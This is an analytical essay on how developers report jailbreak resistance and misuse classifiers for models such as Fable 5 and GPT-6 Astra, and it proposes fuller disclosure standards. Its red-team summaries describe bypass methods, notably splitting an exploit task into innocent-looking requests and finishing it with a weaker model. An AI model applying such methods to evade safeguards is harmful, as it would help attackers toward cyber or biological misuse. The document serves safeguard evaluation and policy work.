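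Each fallback can cause at most one task to fail, so the safeguards must have affected at least 5% of the tasks. The true share could be much larger, because the weaker fallback model would still have solved some of the affected tasks. For example, if falling back lowered the success rate on those tasks by 20 points, an overall loss of 5.1 points would mean that about a quarter of all tasks were affected.

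### 85% fewer biology fallbacks

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while it refined the classifier. An update on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than people with questions about lab results or symptoms.

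A fallback can be a correct block or a false alarm, so a fall in the total does not show how the number of each changed. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for requests that Anthropic wants to block, and the new one causes 150 on the same set of requests. Those 150 could include all 100 of the correct blocks or none of them.

| Fallbacks (illustration) | Old classifier | New classifier, case 1 | New classifier, case 2 |
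|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or dual-use requests | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Harmless requests | 900 | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

The reduction is 85% in both cases. In the first, the new classifier misses nothing that the old one caught, and in the second it misses 40 more requests. The main text of Anthropic's announcement gives no miss rate for either classifier. It says the new one still "generally" triggers on such content, which fits the first case better but is compatible with a miss rate of 1% or 10%.

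If the new classifier catches everything in scope that the old one did, an outsider can still conclude that at least 85% of the old classifier's fallbacks were for requests outside that scope. Its precision would then be at most 15% by the standard Anthropic adopted in August. If the new classifier misses more in-scope requests than the old one did, the old one's precision could have been higher.

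### Red-teaming before the release of Fable 5

For more detail on misses, an outsider has to consult the system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes tests of the cyber safeguards by the company and several outside groups. Most of the tests used a set of realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that earlier Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

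| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
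| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | A working browser exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
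| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single question answered |

The first and last rows are the most instructive to compare. Both testers had the final launch version of the safeguards and asked single harmful questions about cyberattacks. The unnamed partner used public jailbreaks and measured a miss rate of 0%, but the UK institute's experts developed their own attack and got past the safeguards within hours. A reader who saw only the 0% would have expected the safeguards to be far stronger.

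The private bounty adds little evidence that Fable 5 is well protected, even though participants attacked Fable 5 itself and never succeeded. The public bounty produced two jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts. At that rate, the private bounty's 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 on average, so zero was the most likely result even if the two systems were equally strong. Anthropic also warns that the private bounty's participants had no direct programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

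Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5. The attacker was the same each time, so these results are the card's best evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than its predecessors'. The new safeguards may still be weaker than the results suggest, because Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, and the classifiers may have learned to recognise that attacker's methods.

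Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. They failed within hours on single questions but held against long attacks carried out from start to finish for the two or three days that the UK institute had before release, so whether they met the expectation depends on which measure is used. The institute's testing was still going on. It cautioned that it had needed much of that time to adapt its methods, so the times are a poor basis for comparing Fable 5 with other systems.

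### A second "over 99%", and two misleading rates

The same card contains another detection rate above 99%. In ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, or 99.3%, after 27 turns on average.

Nobody was trying to hide anything from the classifier in these episodes, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it detects jailbreaks. The episodes also averaged 27 turns, and a flag on turn 27 counts as a full detection even if the model did useful work for an attacker on the first 26. Much of that early work was probably harmless preparation, but the detection rate doesn't distinguish early flags from late ones.

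Anthropic's general safety tests, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, evidently measure Fable 5's training much more than its cyber and biology classifiers. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of single harmful requests in these tests. Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested without deployment safeguards, scored 97.09%, and the difference is within the margin of error. A reader who took Fable 5's failure rate of about 3% as the classifiers' miss rate would therefore be using the wrong number.

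The low refusal rate on harmless requests is similarly misleading. Fable 5 declined only 0.01% of these requests when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). But the test counts only prompts that the model declined to engage with, and when a classifier fires, another model usually answers. These answers presumably don't count as refusals, so the classifiers' false-positive rate could be much higher than 0.01%.

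### What the Fable 5.1 card adds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 comes closer to describing an operating point, because it covers both the harmful requests a deployed system missed and the harmless ones the same system blocked. Anthropic says the classifiers "fully saturate" the test of harmful cyber requests, meaning that they flagged essentially every example. They also blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, though still more than Opus 5's. Together, these results suggest that the classifiers themselves improved and that Anthropic did not just raise the threshold.

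However, a saturated test can't measure further improvement, and the choice of examples may have inflated some of the results. For its tests on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, and a language model graded the samples. If those probes resemble the one in the safeguard, harmful requests that the safeguard's probe misses will rarely enter the test. Suppose, for illustration, that the probe detects 80% of harmful requests and the larger classifier catches all of those. The test would show a detection rate of 100%, although a fifth of harmful requests got through.

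Anthropic also reran its automated attacker and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It had changed the set of tasks and the grader since June, but it retested both models with the new versions, so the comparison between them is fair. Because of those changes, the new results can't be compared with the 5% in the earlier card.

The outside tests show how much a result can depend on the definition of success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It reported 11 candidate breaks, which Anthropic then reviewed:

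- In one, the model found and fixed a vulnerability, as Anthropic's policy allows.
- In six, the testers divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and got no working exploit.
- In four, they divided the task in the same way and got a working exploit with help from a second, weaker model.

Fable 5.1 never produced a complete exploit alone. The number of successes is therefore zero if the guarded model has to do all the work, and four if only the attacker's final result counts. The second count measures task-level success but not uplift, because the weaker model might have succeeded without help. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well unaided, which would make the uplift close to zero. This is a reasonable but untested guess for well-known vulnerabilities. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would have tested it.

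Two other groups had less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, used an automated attacker that obtained useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. By the 3/n rule, zero successes on 100 harmful questions is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 3% on such questions.

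Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of its severity scale, so this statement doesn't rule out high-severity jailbreaks.

All of these figures also go out of date quickly, so an outsider can't assume that a result for one version holds for the next. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cyber classifier in July, its biology classifier in August, and what the cyber safeguards allow in September. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described cyber and biology safeguards on another new model.

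A number is also hard to judge if nobody has said in advance what would count as failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about the newer model's biology tests and asks what score would have put the model in a higher danger category. Anthropic's "several days" for Fable 5 was at least a rough pass mark for its safeguards, though it didn't specify which kind of jailbreak would count as a failure.

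### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of its previous level. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, so the figures describe the model's own refusals, not the classifiers around it.

An outsider can conclude from this that at most 8.5% of jailbreaks in the same tests can beat the whole system, because an attack has to get past the model as well as the classifiers. The share could be far lower, or close to 8.5% if the classifiers miss the same attacks that get past the model. The limit applies only to single attempts with the attacks in OpenAI's test set.

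OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work, and runs new automated attacks to look for others. The first test, like the one behind Anthropic's 99% figure, covers only attacks the developer already knows. The automated attacks are closer to what an adaptive attacker does, so an outsider would learn more from their results.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, which here means that it handles unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones. OpenAI based this claim on difficult requests taken from real use and red-teaming. In SecureBio's biology test, however, GPT-6 Astra refused more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different requests. But a biologist who relied on OpenAI's general claim would have expected no increase in refusals and might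 well have seen one.

### SecureBio's test of separate layers

SecureBio's later assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is a rare case in which outsiders could test a model with a layer of safeguards removed. SecureBio's testers got access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the model's release. They tested versions with full production safeguards, a version without the biology classifiers, and a version with neither the classifiers nor the model's own biology safeguards.

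SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark on evading the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The version of the model without biology safeguards scored 69.8%, so there was considerable ability for the other layers of protection to restrict. The table shows how often the versions with safeguards refused.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
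|---|---|
| Biology classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, after OpenAI's update | 100% |
| Full production safeguards, throughout | 100% |

Earlier models had refused every such request even without classifiers. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. A tester with access only to the production system would have measured 100% before and after the update, and would not have known that nearly all of the protection came from one layer.

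That matters because if a jailbreak had got one of these requests past the first version's classifiers, the model would probably have helped. SecureBio adds that OpenAI might turn the classifiers off for trusted users, leaving only the model's own refusals. In some of the cases, the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. SecureBio considers this only a partial protection, because the method might also work on the dangerous sequence.

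The 100% result after the update is good evidence that the repair worked on the requests in SecureBio's benchmark, but weaker evidence about reworded requests or other kinds of biological misuse. SecureBio tested the repair with the same benchmark that had exposed the problem, and OpenAI knew by then what kind of request the model had failed to refuse. For the same reason, blocking one reported technique in over 99% of cases is weak evidence about the next technique.

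### The main figures and their gaps

| Developer | Figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 99% of cases of one reported technique blocked (Fable 5) | False-positive rate, number and variety of attempts, success after adaptation |
| Anthropic | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions (Fable 5 at launch) | Share of triggers that were false alarms, and all misses |
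| Anthropic | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks (Fable 5) | Change in the miss rate, and the number of fallbacks before the update |
| Anthropic | Two single-task jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours (Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's) | Success with automated attacks, or against Fable 5's own probe |
| Anthropic | 5% of tasks completed by an automated attacker (Fable 5) | Success of attackers unlike those used in training, and harmless requests blocked |
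| Anthropic | No complete exploit from the model alone in 74 hours (Fable 5.1) | What the weaker model could have done unaided |
| OpenAI | 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests refused (GPT-6 Astra) | What the classifiers add, success after retries, harmless requests refused |
| OpenAI, tested by SecureBio | 100% of screening-evasion requests refused (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Resistance to jailbreaks and to other kinds of request |

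## What disclosure would let outsiders judge a safeguard?

An outsider needs about eight kinds of information to judge a misuse classifier. Each prevents a particular mistake that readers can easily make when they see only a single figure. A developer that tests its safeguards properly will already have most of this information.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Detection rate at several low false-positive rates, with confidence limits and the rate at which the product runs | Relying on a threshold the product doesn't use, or on too few tests |
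| Separate results for each type of harm and attack | Letting easy cases hide a blind spot |
| Source and variety of the test data, and the grader's error rates | Assuming that the result applies to very different requests |
| Attackers' success against attempts, hours and money | Treating a single-attempt miss rate as the chance of stopping an attacker |
| Red-teamers' skill, access, hours and stopping rule | Mistaking a weak attack for a strong safeguard |
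| Harmful tasks completed, with the model and without it | Counting blocked requests when harmless-looking pieces are enough |
| Blocks before a ban, price of a new account, repair times | Assuming that attackers can retry forever, or not at all |
| Date, version and deployment tested | Applying an old result to a system that has changed |

### How much detail the items need

A detection rate at a very low false-positive rate is worth reporting only if the test included enough harmless requests. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adopts this rule for its work on a detector that looks for attacks in a model's internal signals. It allows a detection rate at 0.1% false positives only if the number of harmless examples supports it. Otherwise, the figure is marked as unreported rather than estimated from a smoothed curve. For claims about real use, the paper also requires the number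 of false alarms per 10,000 harmless runs and the precision at the expected base rate.

The detector with the highest average detection rate may not be the safest. Guo and colleagues tested detectors on 40 attack methods, leaving each method out of training before testing on it. A simple detector that looked only at the text caught 92.7% of attacks on average, and one that used internal signals caught 90.7%. On their worst methods, the first caught nothing and the second caught 0.5%. The detector that Guo and colleagues designed averaged 81.1% but caught at least half of the attacks for every method. All three had false-positive rates below 1%. Because an attacker can choose the method, the third detector is probably the safest of the three.

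A total can also hide a change in one field. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, gives separate results for five fields. When an expert chose the attacks, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and its successor, Grok 4.5, had none. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

The same report shows why readers need the grader's error rates. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a field, as judged by an automated grader. Compared with human labels, the grader missed 23.6% of true successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology the grader missed about a third of successes, so even a perfect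 jailbreak would score only about 67%. The errors can't be that even, because ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 counted as universal in biology under the same grader. Still, a finding of no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety than it would be with a better grader.

To report effort, Clymer and colleagues propose a separate curve for each red-teamer, which would show how far the best attacker got. When red-teamers find nothing, the developer can still report a minimum likely cost of breaking the model, as Timm and colleagues do for the models they failed to break. However, their attacks were all fixed in advance, so that minimum doesn't cover an attacker who adapts.

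### The list filled in

Suppose a developer truthfully announces that its classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests. The table gives each item on the list for that classifier. All figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Disclosure (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Detection at 1% false positives | 99% (98.5–99.4%) |
| Detection at 0.1% | 93% (91.8–94.0%) |
| Detection at 0.05%, where the product runs | 88% (86.5–89.4%) |
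| Detection at 0.001% | Unreported, because 200,000 harmless requests would give only about two false alarms |
| By type of harm, at 0.05% | Cyberattacks 94%, chemical weapons 85%, biological weapons 52% |
| Test data | 2,000 distinct harmful requests, 1,400 of them about cyberattacks, with no jailbreaks |
| Red-teamers | Ten experts with ordinary customer access, who stopped after 40 hours each |
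| Red-teamers who completed a whole task | None after 1 hour, two after 10 hours, six after 40 hours, at a median cost of $400 |
| Ten other experts with only a weaker, open model | One completed a task |
| Bans and repairs | Ban on the 25th block, median repair time 12 days |
| Version | Red-teamed in March, retrained in May, not red-teamed since |

Someone who read only the announcement would expect one harmful request in a hundred to get through. At the threshold the product uses, about one in eight gets through, and nearly half of those about biological weapons do. If misses were independent, an attacker would have a 96% chance of getting at least one request through before the ban on the 25th block, compared with 22% at the advertised miss rate.

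The model also raises the share of experts who complete a task from one in ten to six in ten. The size of that increase is uncertain, because six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between 31% and 83%. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the impression that "99% blocked" gives.

A government that read only the announcement might conclude that the safeguard was good enough for a model with dangerous abilities in all three fields. The full list supports only the much narrower conclusion that the classifier would stop most casual requests for help with cyberattacks but doesn't justify releasing a model that could help build a biological weapon. Nobody yet knows how well the retrained version resists experts. A competitor that advertised 95%, measured in every field at the threshold its product uses, would give better protection against single requests despite looking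 worse.

### What existing guidance asks for

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute proposed a five-step process for developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, which attackers they have to stop, and any assumptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including limits on access and measures that keep the protection working over time.
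3. Collect evidence, for example from red-teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks, with outsiders either gathering or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

The institute suggests showing the justification to relevant outsiders and perhaps publishing a redacted version. It accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers. The first of its five steps, writing the requirement before the tests, is especially useful to outsiders because they can then check whether the results meet it. But the steps don't prescribe any error rates, so a developer could follow all five and still publish only "99% blocked".

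*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, asks developers to report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. Developers would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they are bypassed. The paper recommends a separate report for each major deployment, since one model may have looser safeguards for some customers than for others.

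Tests of dangerous abilities already have a reporting standard called STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts, including some at AI companies. It first covered chemistry and biology benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the standard and found that each contained useful details that the other two left out. This suggests companies could disclose more, since a rival has often published the missing detail without obvious harm.

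### Would disclosure help attackers?

Some disclosure would help attackers. An attacker could use the 52% in the invented table to choose which field to try first. Knowing how a defence works can also help, as Nasr and colleagues found with their automated search.

Security engineers often answer with Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Guo and colleagues follow it by assuming that attackers know their detector's design. The principle doesn't fit misuse classifiers perfectly, because they have no key that the operator can replace after a leak. Still, anyone with an account can learn by trial and error what a classifier blocks. Hiding that a classifier is weak in some field therefore probably delays a determined attacker only briefly, while customers and governments may not learn of the weakness for months.

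Test results are also much less useful to an attacker than working methods. Timm and colleagues published the number of universal jailbreaks they found and the cost of finding one, but they removed operational details. They sent the companies an unredacted version before publication and offer it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. Developers could divide their own disclosures in a similar way:

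| Reader | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Error rates, effort curves, test conditions and dates, with serious weak spots added after repair |
| Vetted researchers | Samples of the test requests, results by attack method, weak spots awaiting repair |
| Government testers | Working jailbreaks, live thresholds, versions with single layers switched off |

Concern about attackers may not be the only reason for secrecy. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI found that the methods and results of companies' biological risk tests were often very opaque. It thought the danger of spreading harmful information was unlikely to fully explain this.

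### Gaming, frequent changes and cost

A developer can game a published test by training its classifier on the test requests. For this reason, the UK institute planned from the start to keep the details of its methods confidential and publish selected results, according to the trade association techUK (2024). Testers can also publish the scoring rules and keep the requests private. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of their attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, so a developer can't simply memorise them.

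However, their ranking can also be gamed more crudely. All 360 test requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. Adding false-positive rates to the ranking would prevent this.

Some developers change their classifiers every few weeks, so a report may be out of date by the time it appears. These changes can greatly affect protection. The detector designed by Guo and colleagues caught 78.1% of attacks from unfamiliar categories on models for which they had set its threshold. On a new model, with the old threshold, it caught 5.0%. It still ranked attacks above harmless requests fairly well (area under the ROC curve of 0.915), so most of the loss came from the threshold. A developer can automatically rerun a fixed test on every version. Human red-teaming takes longer, so each update should include the date of the last red-team test and a list of changes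 since then.

Tests are expensive, particularly adaptive ones, but testers can avoid much of the cost by stopping early. Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests and four models would take 2.16 million trials. Timm and colleagues first ran the attacks on 40 requests, which took 240,000 trials, and continued only with those that succeeded on at least half of the requests in a field. The UK AI Security Institute has released a free tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The cost might justify lighter duties for small developers, but it is a poor reason to excuse the few companies with the most capable models, which already spend thousands of hours on red-teaming.

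### Who checks the figures

A developer could keep its test data secret and still let an independent tester check the published summary. The tester would run a private set of requests through the live product and report publicly whether the results matched the developer's claims. Testers learn more with deeper access. For example, SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals only because OpenAI let it test the model without the classifiers.

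People who favour such checks disagree about who should carry them out. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, argues for a competitive market of independent verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier companies, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A verifier that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so a private market would need rules about who appoints verifiers.

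### What the law requires

The EU's rules and the laws in California and New York don't require developers to publish miss rates, false-positive rates or the results of adaptive attacks. The two state laws and a third in Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Such a summary could include a claim of "99% blocked". The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would be hard to prove that an unrepresentative threshold made a true figure misleading. Developers generally don't have to report a jailbreak that has caused no harm.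 New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

These laws rely on frameworks that companies write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria, observe that new legislation increasingly includes them in reporting requirements. A company can therefore comply without measuring its classifiers' false-positive rate if its framework never promised to do so.

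The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring adaptive tests. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess how far attackers could circumvent their safeguards and to report to the EU's AI Office, but the code doesn't set a standard list of error rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework in the code's terms, with headings for model reports, adequacy assessments, incidents and public transparency. Most of the detail goes to the regulator, and the public receives at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive material.

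The United States has no equivalent federal law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A company could produce all of these documents without publishing any error rates, though an auditor might ask for them.

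*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress by early December. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could measure error rates themselves even if the law didn't mention error rates.

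### Testing by permission

For now, many government tests depend on the developer's consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. SecureBio had only three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so a 17-day gap could take up most of the time available for pre-release testing.

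Even a willing developer may not provide what a tester needs. For example, a configuration problem kept the UK institute from checking the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. A tester with a legal right of access could have insisted on a working version before release. Testers who rely on a developer's goodwill for access also have a reason to soften their findings, though the UK institute's reports of universal jailbreaks show no sign of this.

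A legal right would achieve little without enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal testing requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI, the US testing centre, could keep up with their releases. Officials also need figures to compare new findings with. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how concerns about Fable 5's safeguards reached the government informally and officials improvised. With an effort curve for Fable 5 and an agreed pass mark already in hand, they could have checked whether the Amazon researchers' bypass was worse than the tests had predicted.
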